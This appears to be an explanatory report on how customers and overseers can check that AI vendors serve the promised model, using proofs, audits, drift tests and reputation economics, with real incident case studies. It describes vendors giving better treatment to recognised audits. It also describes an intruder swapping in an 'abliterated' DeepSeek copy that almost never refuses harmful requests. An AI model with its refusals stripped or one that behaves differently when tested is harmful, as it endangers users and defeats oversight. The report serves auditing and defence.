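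These systems prove the computations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas real services use decimals that the hardware rounds. The two versions can diverge over a long answer, so an honest vendor may be unable to produce a proof.

Song's system instead records the real calculation while the model answers, then proves randomly chosen pieces of it. Proving one response from a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on one chip. Checking a proof of that size took about 10 milliseconds. Song is an independent researcher, the work is a preprint from November 2026, and part of the argument that the system preserves secrecy is unfinished, so others need to confirm these figures.

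Customers need to know that, with the default settings, a vendor could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and always pass the random checks. A vendor that routed an entire request to a cheaper model would fail, because every piece of that calculation would be wrong. Song set the threshold at a half with this kind of cheating in mind. Lowering it to a tenth would raise the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and make proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

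The commitment can also cover the hidden instructions and the reasoning budget, so a vendor that secretly reduced the model's reasoning effort could not prove its answers. The system does not protect the customer if the model reasons less on its own.

| Method | What the customer or overseer must have | Cost to the vendor | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Published code and a hash of the weights | Under 1% to 3% of speed with adapted software | Flaws in the chips; services the vendor does not attest |
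| Re-running with a known seed | The weights | Almost none | Proprietary models, unless the overseer works inside |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The vendor's commitment to its weights | Seconds to minutes per answer on small and medium models | Cheating below the threshold, where only samples are proved |

For a downloadable model, re-running is the obvious choice today because it is inexpensive and needs little from the vendor. For a proprietary model, attestation is the only one of these methods whose overhead looks low enough for ordinary traffic. None of these methods can show what the vendor did with the customer's data after answering, or how it tested the model before release.

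### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Somebody has to read the vendor's records to answer those questions, and companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who reports a problem may lose the client, and one known for leniency attracts new clients. If the client only wants a clean report, the auditor can also save money by doing less work.

The Indian state of Gujarat had such a system for industrial pollution. From 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year to visit three times, measure pollution and report to the regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

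Plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. Doing the audit properly would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules:

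- *Random assignment.* The researchers picked each plant's auditor, and the plant could not replace the one it got.
- *Central payment.* Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever they reported.
- *Back-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again, without warning, for a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The typical back-check came ten days after the audit.
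- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that they might. For particles from boiler chimneys, these auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors often reported figures just under the limit. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

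| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors working under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

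In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was lower by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee and report no more honestly, and back-checks alone would not stop plants from shopping for a lenient auditor. As the table shows, the new rules did not end false reporting. Both groups of plants also knew the date of each audit, so they could still clean up for the visit.

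Much of this would transfer to AI. Vendors could pay into a fund that assigns evaluators at random, and a second team could repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeating a test on a stored version of a model is easier than measuring a chimney again ten days later, when conditions may have changed. A judgement about whether a safety team had enough time to do its job would be harder to repeat. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year, whereas few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. Random assignment gives less protection if every evaluator will meet every vendor again within a couple of years.

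### How Chinese cities won over their monitors

An independent auditor may not stay independent. In China, city leaders' careers depend partly on air quality, and cities used to run their own monitoring stations. Although the stations were automatic, officials had water sprayed near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the equipment and took it out again when the readings became suspiciously low.

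Automating pollution monitoring had still helped. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) found in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* that reported levels of coarse particles rose by about 35% when cities switched to automatic monitoring, which suggests that officials had been substantially underreporting pollution.

In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six companies to run them. It chose the companies by tender, paid them itself, and gave each one cities scattered across several provinces so that none would grow close to local officials. This resembles the Gujarat reform, but without the random back-checks.

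*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how cities got around the reform. Each of the six companies also sold environmental equipment and services, and a city could buy these from the company that ran its stations. After the reform, the probability that a city had given a contract to the company that monitored it rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted.

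After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellite measurements did not change. Officials also took fewer air pollution enforcement actions against factories within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues estimate that these contracts undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed them.

The study infers collusion from the pattern and doesn't document a specific deal. Satellites measure air quality less precisely than stations do, but better equipment or a real clean-up would probably have shown up in the satellite data. It is also hard to see why either would follow a purchase from this one company.

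Rules for AI evaluators therefore have to cover all their dealings with a vendor, not only the audit fee. A vendor could offer an evaluator consulting work, free computing, early access to new models or a job. Fisman and colleagues suggest that a ban on side contracts might have discouraged companies from bidding for the monitoring work. A similar ban could discourage AI evaluators, who often need the vendor's goodwill to do any research. An overseer could at least require evaluators to publish what they receive from vendors.

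### What overseers can demand

At the end of 2026, the European Commission has the strongest powers to look inside a vendor. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, including records of how the developer trained and tested a model. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing access.

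These powers could show how many safety tests a developer ran, what the results were and whether the published account matches them, but they aren't designed to check whether a paying customer got the promised model on a given day. The Act's duties here concern documentation, copyright and serious risks, and they apply to the developer, so a relay that swaps models may not be covered. An evaluation that starts with a formal demand is also an announced audit, so it has the weaknesses already described.

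| Source of access | Position in December 2026 | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission can compel | Training and test records; the model itself |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety plans and serious incidents, as the developer reports them |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Whatever the companies agree to show |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Promised by the companies | Potentially daily practice, including abandoned tests |
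| A customer's contract | Depends on the contract | Logs, routing records and bills for that customer |

New York's law will require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A false report then becomes a legal risk for the company. But a regulator that learns of incidents only from the company will struggle to notice any that go unreported.

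A voluntary accord depends on companies remaining willing to honor it. A company has the most reason to withdraw, or to interpret its promise narrowly, when it has just discovered something embarrassing, which is also when an overseer most needs the accord. A customer may still find the accord useful, since they can ask a vendor to write the same commitments into a contract.

*Embedded evaluators* are outside experts who work inside the company for a long time. If Anthropic and OpenAI fully keep their promises, these evaluators could learn things that a visiting inspector would miss, such as how many versions of a model the company tried before publishing a score. A company can behave well for a week's inspection, as the American hospitals apparently did, but keeping up a pretense for a year is much harder when an evaluator works in the same office.

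The long stay also makes capture more likely. Evaluators may come to like the company's staff, hope for jobs there, or depend on the company for access to their next project. The evidence from Gujarat and China suggests asking who selects and pays the evaluators, whether the company can remove them, and what other business their employer does with it. It also matters whether evaluators can publish without the company's approval. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and readers had only METR's word that this did not affect its conclusions.

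### Employees who come forward

Insiders can reveal what people in the company knew and intended, which hashes and test logs don't record. According to Volkswagen's plea agreement, supervisors approved a script for an August 2015 meeting with Californian regulators that would have kept the company's emissions cheating secret. An employee ignored the instructions and told the regulators that the cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers and on the road.

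The company formally admitted the cheating two weeks later, after regulators had made clear that they would not certify its diesels for the following year without a proper explanation, so the disclosure was hardly voluntary. A regulator that relies on companies to report their own offences should expect many to do so only after silence has become worse for them than confessing.

Insiders can also be wrong or have a grudge, as the doubts about Yann LeCun's account of Meta's benchmarks illustrate. An overseer should use an insider's statement to decide which records to request. If a former employee says the company tested 27 versions, the test logs should show 27 runs.

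Employees are more likely to speak if the law protects them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating when employees who work on catastrophic risk report a serious danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions would not cover an engineer who reports that customers are getting a cheaper model, since nobody's life is at risk, so the engineer would have to rely on general employment law. In the EU, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

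A customer can add some protection through a contract that forbids the vendor from using confidentiality agreements to stop staff from reporting a breach to the customer, and that names a person outside both companies to receive reports.

Records have to survive until somebody asks for them. At Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi, about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents after hearing that an investigation was coming, according to the plea agreement. If an AI vendor deposits a hash of its routing and test logs with a third party every day, it can keep the logs private but can't change or remove entries later without somebody noticing. The deposit costs next to nothing. The vendor could still write false entries on the day, which is another reason to compare the logs with what customers received and what employees remember.

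## Deciding whether a failed audit shows a fault or a deliberate choice

An audit flags a vendor when its answers differ from the reference by more than chance should allow. The cause may be cheating, but it may also be an honest vendor's unusual settings, a software bug or an intruder on the vendor's servers. The auditor has to work out which, and some natural reactions, such as complaining to the vendor immediately, spoil the evidence.

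### What to do after a flag

1. *Keep the raw evidence.* Copy the logs of the audited requests, along with the reference's answers and the threshold chosen before the audit. Deposit a hash of the files with a third party, so that nobody can later claim the auditor edited them. Faults come and go, and a second look may find nothing.
2. *Repeat the audit with a different test*, using new prompts and another account. A second test helps most if the things that fool it are different from the things that fool the original test.
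3. *Rule out legitimate variation.* Read the vendor's documentation and change records, recount the visible tokens for signs of a hidden system prompt, and run the reference again with any setting the vendor has disclosed.
4. *Ask the vendor* which model, precision and settings served particular requests, and what it released around that time. Any test that relies on the vendor suspecting nothing, such as the two-arm audit, has to come before this.
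5. *Act*, to a degree that fits the evidence.

It is better for the auditor to show the vendor only some of the failed requests and use the rest to check the vendor's explanation. A useful explanation can be tested. If the vendor blames a system prompt, the difference should disappear when the auditor adds that prompt to the reference. If the vendor claims to have fixed a bug, the covert accounts should now pass too, not only the account named in the complaint.

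### How much a flag proves

Suppose 2% of vendors defect and the audit has the running example's power of 0.69 and false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 1,000 vendors, it flags about 14 of the 20 defectors and 49 of the 980 honest vendors, so a flagged vendor has about a 22% chance of being a defector.

Repeated audits are easier to follow with odds. The odds of defection start at 1 to 49, and each flag multiplies them by 0.69/0.05, or 13.8. They are about 0.28 to 1 after one flag, 3.9 to 1 after two, and 54 to 1 after three, or probabilities of 22%, 80% and 98%. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.31/0.95, or about a third, so the probability of defection after a flag and then a pass is 8%.

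This arithmetic assumes that an honest vendor's failures are independent. But an honest vendor with a lasting peculiarity, such as a system prompt the test wasn't calibrated for, will fail every time. The overall false-alarm rate in the table stays at 5%, but the sources of the false alarms change.

| Flags in a row | All false alarms are chance | 1% of honest vendors always fail, the rest by chance | All false alarms come from vendors that always fail |
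|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 80% | 46% | 16% |
| 3 | 98% | 40% | 12% |

In the last column, repeated failures make defection a less likely explanation, because each audit misses some of the defectors, while the honest vendors with the odd setting fail every time.

Changing the test helps only if the two tests don't share a weakness. In Wang and colleagues' hidden-prompt trials, where every alarm was false, model equality testing raised an alarm in seven of the eight trials where the rank test did. Both tests look at the text of the answers, so agreement between them adds little evidence. In one trial, a small Gemma model with customer-service instructions failed all four of the group's tests, including its own tool-call test. Four independent tests with 5% false-alarm rates would all raise false alarms together in only about one in 160,000 audits. The group chose these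 conditions to provoke false alarms, but many real vendors add similar instructions.

The group also audited nine endpoints on the relay OpenRouter. Model equality testing flagged eight, the rank test flagged seven, and the tool-call test flagged two, both of which had also failed the other tests. One of those two, which sold a small Llama model, reported 25 more prompt tokens than it should have, which points to a hidden system prompt. The other, which sold Mistral-Nemo, reported the right number. Nobody outside knows what either was running, but an auditor with limited time should investigate the Mistral-Nemo endpoint first. The tool-call test can also be wrong. When the group added the instructions of an agent framework, it wrongly flagged two of six models.

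### Tracking a service over time

A customer can also compare a service with its own past to look for *drift*, which is any change in how the service behaves over time, whatever the reason. Drift doesn't prove that a vendor has defected, because an announced update also causes it. The comparison also misses a vendor that defected from the first day by serving a cheap substitute.

Drift is common, so it is weak evidence of bad faith. Panin (2026), in *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control*, summarises a study by Ma, Yang and Kästner in which 58.8% of prompt-model combinations lost accuracy after an update. He also cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the share of GPT-4's code that would run directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 because the newer version put extra formatting around the code. Software that ran the answers unedited would have failed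 much more often, although the code itself might have been just as good. Panin heads an AI computing company and wants readers to stop renting models, but he did not conduct either study.

To track a service, the customer sends the same prompts on a schedule and marks the answers by the same rules. Panin suggests checking ten prompts monthly. That would catch a formatting change that broke every answer, but if a model normally gets 90% right, the standard error on ten prompts is over 9 percentage points, so a modest decline would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

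With 100 prompts a day, the standard error is 3 points. A *change-point test* then looks for the moment when the results shifted. One of the oldest, the cumulative sum, works like this when the normal score is 90%:

1. Each day, subtract the score from 90, then subtract an allowance of 1.5 points for ordinary variation.
2. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
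3. Raise the alarm when the total passes 15.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 91 | 88 | 86 | 85 | 84 | 86 | 85 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 11 | 13.5 | 17 |

The alarm goes off on day 7, even though chance alone would produce a score as low as the lowest one here about one day in 25. The total was last at zero on day 1, so the change probably began on day 2. The customer can ask the vendor what it released that day. If the daily results are independent, an unchanged service sets off this alarm about once in two and a half years, and a lasting drop of 5 points sets it off after about five days.

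A vendor can easily learn to recognise prompts that arrive every day, so the customer should also send a second set that changes each time. If scores hold steady on the fixed set but fall on the changing set, either the new prompts are harder or the vendor has lowered quality but exempted the old prompts. Running both sets on an older model, as with rewritten benchmark questions, helps to show which explanation is right.

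### Three incidents

In August and September 2025, three bugs made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing error that began on 5 August at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine load-balancing change then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so users who reached the wrong server tended to stay on it, while others noticed nothing. A second bug put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. The third sometimes dropped the most likely next token, and its behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

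At first, the change-point test above would have taken about ten months on average to raise an alarm, because misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the score by only 0.4 points even if each misrouted request were 50 points less likely to succeed. Anthropic didn't notice the problem through its own evaluations either, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited how many conversations engineers could read. Anthropic investigated after users complained, and engineers found the causes by tracing requests, reproducing errors and undoing recent changes. The company has since promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers.

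It also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Customers can test that by sending the same prompts at busy and quiet hours. During this incident, though, the test could have misled them, because the share of misrouted requests changed from hour to hour for reasons unrelated to rationing.

In the spring of 2026, users of the programming assistant Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes, two of them deliberate:

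- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten delays that could make the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it shipped a feature to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the assistant forgot why it was doing things. The fix came on 10 April.
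- On 16 April, it told the model to keep text between actions to 25 words. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic says that a message in the product explained the lower default and that users could change it. If so, Anthropic supplied a worse product openly, which is not defection. The reasoning bug also doesn't look like deliberate rationing, because it stopped the system from reusing stored work, which drained customers' allowances and probably raised Anthropic's own computing costs.

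Customers still had reasons for suspicion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Many suspected that it was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic told her that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the problems with Claude Code had specific technical causes. Tests by two outside firms didn't settle much, because the firms measured different things and neither could see the cause. The head of one, a security firm, claimed a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The other found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks with the newest Claude model, against 51% with an older one.

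The dispute has moved to court, where plaintiffs in a consolidated California consumer class action, *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation*, allege that Anthropic wrongfully degraded its paid subscriptions between 4 March and 6 May 2026, according to Panin. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) describes what appears to be one of the underlying complaints. In it, a subscriber named Isabelo Pascual argues that customers paid full price while a change on 26 March used up their limits faster at peak hours and other faults weakened Claude Code. *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (Varona, 2026) reports a similar complaint that blames "backend decisions". Anthropic says publicly that it never intentionally degrades its models, and it was still defending the case in mid-November 2026.

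A separate suit concerns how much usage the more expensive plans include, not the quality of the answers. A judge allowed part of it to proceed in November, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. If the degradation case reaches the exchange of evidence, the plaintiffs may obtain internal messages from March, which would be better evidence of motive than any number of test prompts.

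The third incident was a real substitution in which the vendor was a victim. Prime Intellect, which hosts downloadable models, disclosed it in its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*. For 53 hours, an intruder replaced one deployment of the DeepSeek model with an "abliterated" copy, meaning one altered to stop it refusing harmful requests. The copy did as well as the original on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and on τ-bench, a test of tool use, but it almost never refused a request.

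| Set of harmful requests | Refused by the original | Refused by the copy |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench (100) | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT (313) | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench (240) | 198 | 0 |

The notice doesn't explain how Prime Intellect discovered the swap. The company's investigators recovered the attacker's software and examined the disks and memory of the machines involved, so the evidence comes from the vendor, though a hosting company has little to gain from inventing a break-in. Prime Intellect doesn't log requests, so customers need their own records to follow its advice and review their outputs from those days.

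The incidents also needed different checks from outside.

| Incident | What outsiders could see | What established the cause | A check that could have caught it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Contradictory complaints; odd characters in answers | Engineers reproducing errors and reversing changes | The same prompts sent to Anthropic and to a cloud company that also sells Claude |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Forgetfulness, weaker code, limits running out | Internal testing of each change | Sessions resumed after an hour's break; the same tasks sent through the API |
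| Prime Intellect, 2026 | Almost no refusals | The vendor's forensic work | A few harmful requests every day |

The stray characters did not appear on the two cloud platforms that sell Claude, and far fewer of those platforms' requests went to the wrong servers. A customer can therefore use a cloud platform as a partial reference for a proprietary model, although the comparison won't reveal a change that the developer makes everywhere.

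For the DeepSeek swap, ten harmful requests a day would have been plenty. An honest service that refuses 98% of them would answer three or more of the ten on about one day in 1,200, while the altered copy would answer nearly all of them. The customer should get the vendor's permission first, since these requests look like misuse. Choosing the requests that the model refuses most reliably would also help.

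### Signs of a deliberate choice

With more flags, an auditor can establish that a service differs from what the vendor sold, but not whether the difference is deliberate, because a misrouting bug and a secret routing rule can produce identical answers. Suppose that among vendors with a real shortfall, faulty ones are twice as common as cheating ones. The odds of cheating are then 1 to 2, and if both kinds of vendor produce the same answers, the odds stay the same however many flags the auditor collects. To tell them apart, the auditor needs evidence that is more likely to appear when a vendor is cheating than when it has made a mistake.

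*Degradation that spares recognised audits* is the strongest sign of deliberate choice available from outside. Suppose 60% of cheating vendors treat announced tests better and only 5% of faults happen to look that way (both figures are invented). Finding such a gap then multiplies the odds of cheating by 12, so odds of 1 to 2 become 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. But a gap can also be innocent. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the reasoning bug partly because of an experiment that ran only inside the company, so they were testing something slightly better than customers had. To rule out a fault tied to one account or server, the auditor can swap the accounts and announce the one that used to be covert. Better treatment caused by a deliberate rule should move to the newly announced account, whereas an accidental fault should stay where it was.

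The relay audits by Fang and colleagues hinted at *price-linked routing*, but this is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice, because an honest vendor may put its lowest-paying customers on its most crowded servers, where faults are more common. A fault that saved the vendor money is also weak evidence, since engineers introduce many faults while trying to make a service faster or cheaper. The 2025 compiler bug at Anthropic was in a shortcut meant to do that.

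*Concealment* covers false model names on responses, deleted logs, and denials that the vendor's own records contradict. Changing explanations are weaker evidence than they seem. Volkswagen's employees gave regulators mechanical excuses for a scheme they knew about, but a company still looking for a bug will also change its explanation. To distinguish the two, the auditor should find out who knew what and when by asking for dated release records and the first internal report of the problem.

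### Matching the response to the evidence

How confident the customer needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. In the running example, a 10% substitution costs the customer $8,000 a month, or $96,000 over a year. If moving to another vendor costs $50,000, leaving saves money on average over that year when the probability of substitution is above about 52%. One flag puts the probability at only 22%. Two flags put it above the threshold if the errors are independent, but just below it if even 1% of honest vendors always fail the test.

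| What the auditor has | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| One flag | Repeat the audit quietly; accuse nobody |
| Flags from tests with different weaknesses, and no documented explanation | Question the vendor; move sensitive work; prepare a second supplier |
| A confirmed shortfall with an accidental or unknown cause | Ask for a refund and a dated fix; review affected work; audit more often for a few months |
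| A confirmed shortfall that the vendor knew about and hid | Leave, which is also the customer's main penalty; report it to a regulator; publish |

A customer seldom needs proof of intent to ask for a refund, because receiving something other than what they paid for usually gives them a claim for breach of contract, whether or not the vendor did it deliberately. Publishing an accusation of fraud does require that proof. Wang and colleagues warn that a failed test doesn't prove misconduct, and even a well-supported public report should describe the measurement. An auditor can defend the statement "8 of 200 answers were unusual for this model, and the limit was 5" against any vendor, but "the vendor swapped the model to save money" is safe to publish only when somebody has records that show it.

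## What repeated dealings and reputation can enforce

A customer who catches a vendor cheating can usually do little to punish it beyond taking the business elsewhere. The audit rates in the earlier sections are based on the assumption that this would cost the vendor $600,000. The real loss depends on how profitable the customer is, how long it would have stayed, and whether anyone else hears why it left.

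### When future profit keeps a vendor honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of lost business is enough by itself to make firms keep their promises. In their model no court enforces promises, customers cannot judge quality before they buy, and managers place no value on honesty. If a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and stops buying.

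Even then, a firm that charges a fully competitive price, which only covers its costs, will cheat because it earns nothing from honest sales and so loses nothing when customers leave. Firms stay honest only if the price includes a premium and the future premiums are worth more to them today than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that customers pay for honest treatment.

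Their customers notice cheating at once. An AI vendor's customers may take months to notice, or may never notice, so the condition must include the probability of detection. Let π be the vendor's monthly profit from a customer, *k* the monthly saving from defecting, δ the monthly discount factor, and *h* the probability that the customer detects a month's defection and leaves.

1. The profit from next month onwards is worth δπ + δ²π + … today, which adds up to δπ/(1 − δ).
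2. Defecting this month gains *k* and loses that future profit with probability *h*, an expected loss of *h*δπ/(1 − δ).
3. Honesty therefore pays when *h* is at least *k*(1 − δ)/(πδ).

A vendor that plans to defect every month faces the same choice each time, so the condition is the same.

In the running example π is $50,000 and *k* is $4,000. A δ of 12/13 makes the future profit worth twelve months' profit, or $600,000. This could mean that the vendor is very impatient, but a more realistic reading is that the customer has a one-in-13 chance each month of leaving for some unrelated reason. Honesty then pays if *h* is at least 0.67% a month. To achieve that, an audit with a power of 0.69 has to take place in about 1% of months, the same as the one-period audit rate from before.

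A relay with a thin margin is much harder to keep honest. Suppose it charges the same $100,000 a month and pays the developer $95,000. If it sends 10% of requests to a model that costs 80% less, it saves $7,600 a month, while twelve months of honest profit come to only $60,000. To deter this, the customer would need a 12.7% chance of catching it each month. Replacing the model on every request would save $76,000 a month, so the relay would gain even if it were certain to lose the customer a month later.

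A very low price is therefore a warning sign. A high price is weaker reassurance, because customers can't tell whether it reflects a healthy margin or an inefficient firm, as Klein and Leffler acknowledge.

Klein and Leffler add that a firm puts up a kind of collateral when it spends money it couldn't recover if it closed. Advertising, a shop fitted out for one business and specialised machines all lose most of their value when the customers leave. Such spending also shows customers that the firm expects to stay in business for a while. A relay with no brand and a few rented servers has hardly any collateral to lose.

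### The last month, lock-in and new names

The condition assumes there is always more profit to come, but the remaining profit shrinks as a fixed contract runs out. The table gives the monthly probability of detection that the customer needs, calculated without discounting.

| Months of profit still to come | To deter 10% substitution | To deter full substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.67% | 6.7% |
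| 6 | 1.3% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 27% |
| 1 | 8% | 80% |
| None | No probability is enough | No probability is enough |

Klein and Leffler point out that cheating can spread backwards from the last month. A customer who expects to be cheated in month 12 will pay only for the cheap model that month. The vendor then has no premium left to lose after month 11, so it cheats in month 11 too, and so on back to the start. This happens only if both sides know the final date. If customers know only that the vendor will eventually stop selling, the premium can still keep it honest.

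So it helps to leave renewal open until late in the contract. The customer can also hold back part of the final payment until it has audited a sample of the last month's requests. If the audit has a 0.69 chance of detecting a 10% substitution, the customer would have to hold back about $5,800 to deter it. Deterring full substitution would take $40,000, even if the audit were certain to catch it.

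Lock-in raises the necessary probability of detection, just as it raised the audit rate. If only one customer in ten leaves after catching the vendor, the necessary probability rises from 0.67% to 6.7%. But a locked-in customer also stays longer when nothing goes wrong, which makes the account worth more to the vendor. If the customer would have stayed 36 months instead of 12, the necessary probability falls to about 2.2%, still more than three times the original.

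A vendor that can come back under a new name has less to lose. Klein and Leffler assume this can't happen, which seems a poor assumption for shadow APIs, since individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues found. If a vendor could replace the lost account within two months, getting caught would cost it $100,000 instead of $600,000. The customer would then need a 4% chance of detection each month to deter 10% substitution, and 40% to deter full substitution. Overseers can make it harder to return under a new name by checking who owns a relay and asking for a deposit. Customers can distrust newcomers, although this also hurts the honest ones.

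### Reputation as a belief about the vendor

*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) distinguishes two meanings of "reputation" in economics. In one, the word only describes an arrangement in which customers leave a vendor after a lapse. In the other, customers are unsure what type of vendor they face, and its reputation is the probability they assign to its being a type that keeps its promises whatever the temptation.

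The second idea came from a puzzle similar to the contract that unravels from its last month. A chain store has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. Fighting a rival with price cuts costs the chain more than tolerating it. In the last town the chain would tolerate the rival, since no later rival is watching. It then has no reason to fight in the town before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Every rival should therefore enter, and the chain should never fight.

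*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) found that a little doubt about whether a chain store gains from fighting can keep rivals out. Suppose the chain faces one rival in each town, and the rivals think there is a 10% chance that it is "strong", meaning that it gains from fighting. Each rival enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below half. A weak chain would then fight an early rival, because giving in would prove that it is weak and bring in all the others. The rivals can work this out, so they stay out until the last three towns. With 100 towns, 97 rivals never enter.

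In the third town from the end, the rival enters. A weak chain fights it with probability 1/3, so the overall chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3, or 40%. If the chain fights, the next rival raises its estimate that the chain is strong from 10% to 25%.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) argues that a firm can rationally lose money fighting its first challengers because the reputation deters later ones. An AI vendor has a similar reason to build a reputation, but it does so to attract customers. A dishonest vendor can profit by imitating an honest one, even under a contract with a known end, provided customers think that some vendors really are honest. Customers get what they paid for while the imitation lasts, but a clean record is then weak evidence about what the vendor will do in the contract's final months.

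Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied one long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived players, each of whom can see everything that happened before. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives a short proof of the key step, which limits the number of periods in which the short-lived players can doubt a player that always acts the same way, as an honest vendor would.

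Suppose customers start with a 1% belief that a vendor is the type that always keeps its promise, and every month they see the vendor keep it. Each time, they update by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence), dividing that belief by the probability they had given to the promise being kept that month. If that probability was 50% or less, the belief at least doubles. Six doublings would take it from 1% to 64%, and a seventh would take it past 100%, which is impossible. There can therefore be at most six months in which customers give the vendor a 50% chance or less of keeping its promise, though these need not be the first six.

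In general, the limit is the logarithm of the starting belief divided by the logarithm of the threshold. With a starting belief of 0.1%, the limit is nine months. If instead customers buy only when they are more than 90% confident, the limit rises to 43 months, which is a long time for a vendor that expects an account to last a year.

A few bad months hardly matter to a patient enough vendor. Mailath illustrates this with a firm that earns 2 per period if it always makes an effort and customers trust it, and 1 if it never does and they don't. If customers have no doubt about the firm's type, a moderately patient firm could earn anywhere between 1 and 2. Once they think there is even a tiny chance that it is the type that always makes an effort, a patient firm can be sure of nearly 2.

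### Why reputations wear out

Customers of an AI vendor don't see what it did each month, only audit results, which are sometimes wrong. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) shows that this kind of imperfect monitoring makes reputations temporary.

Suppose an audit flags 5% of honest vendors and 69% of defecting ones. If customers thought a newcomer had a 50% chance of being honest, one flag would cut that to 7%. If they thought an established vendor had a 99.9% chance of being honest, the same flag would cut that only to 98.6%, because a false alarm would be much more likely than a defection. The established vendor can therefore defect occasionally with almost no damage to its reputation.

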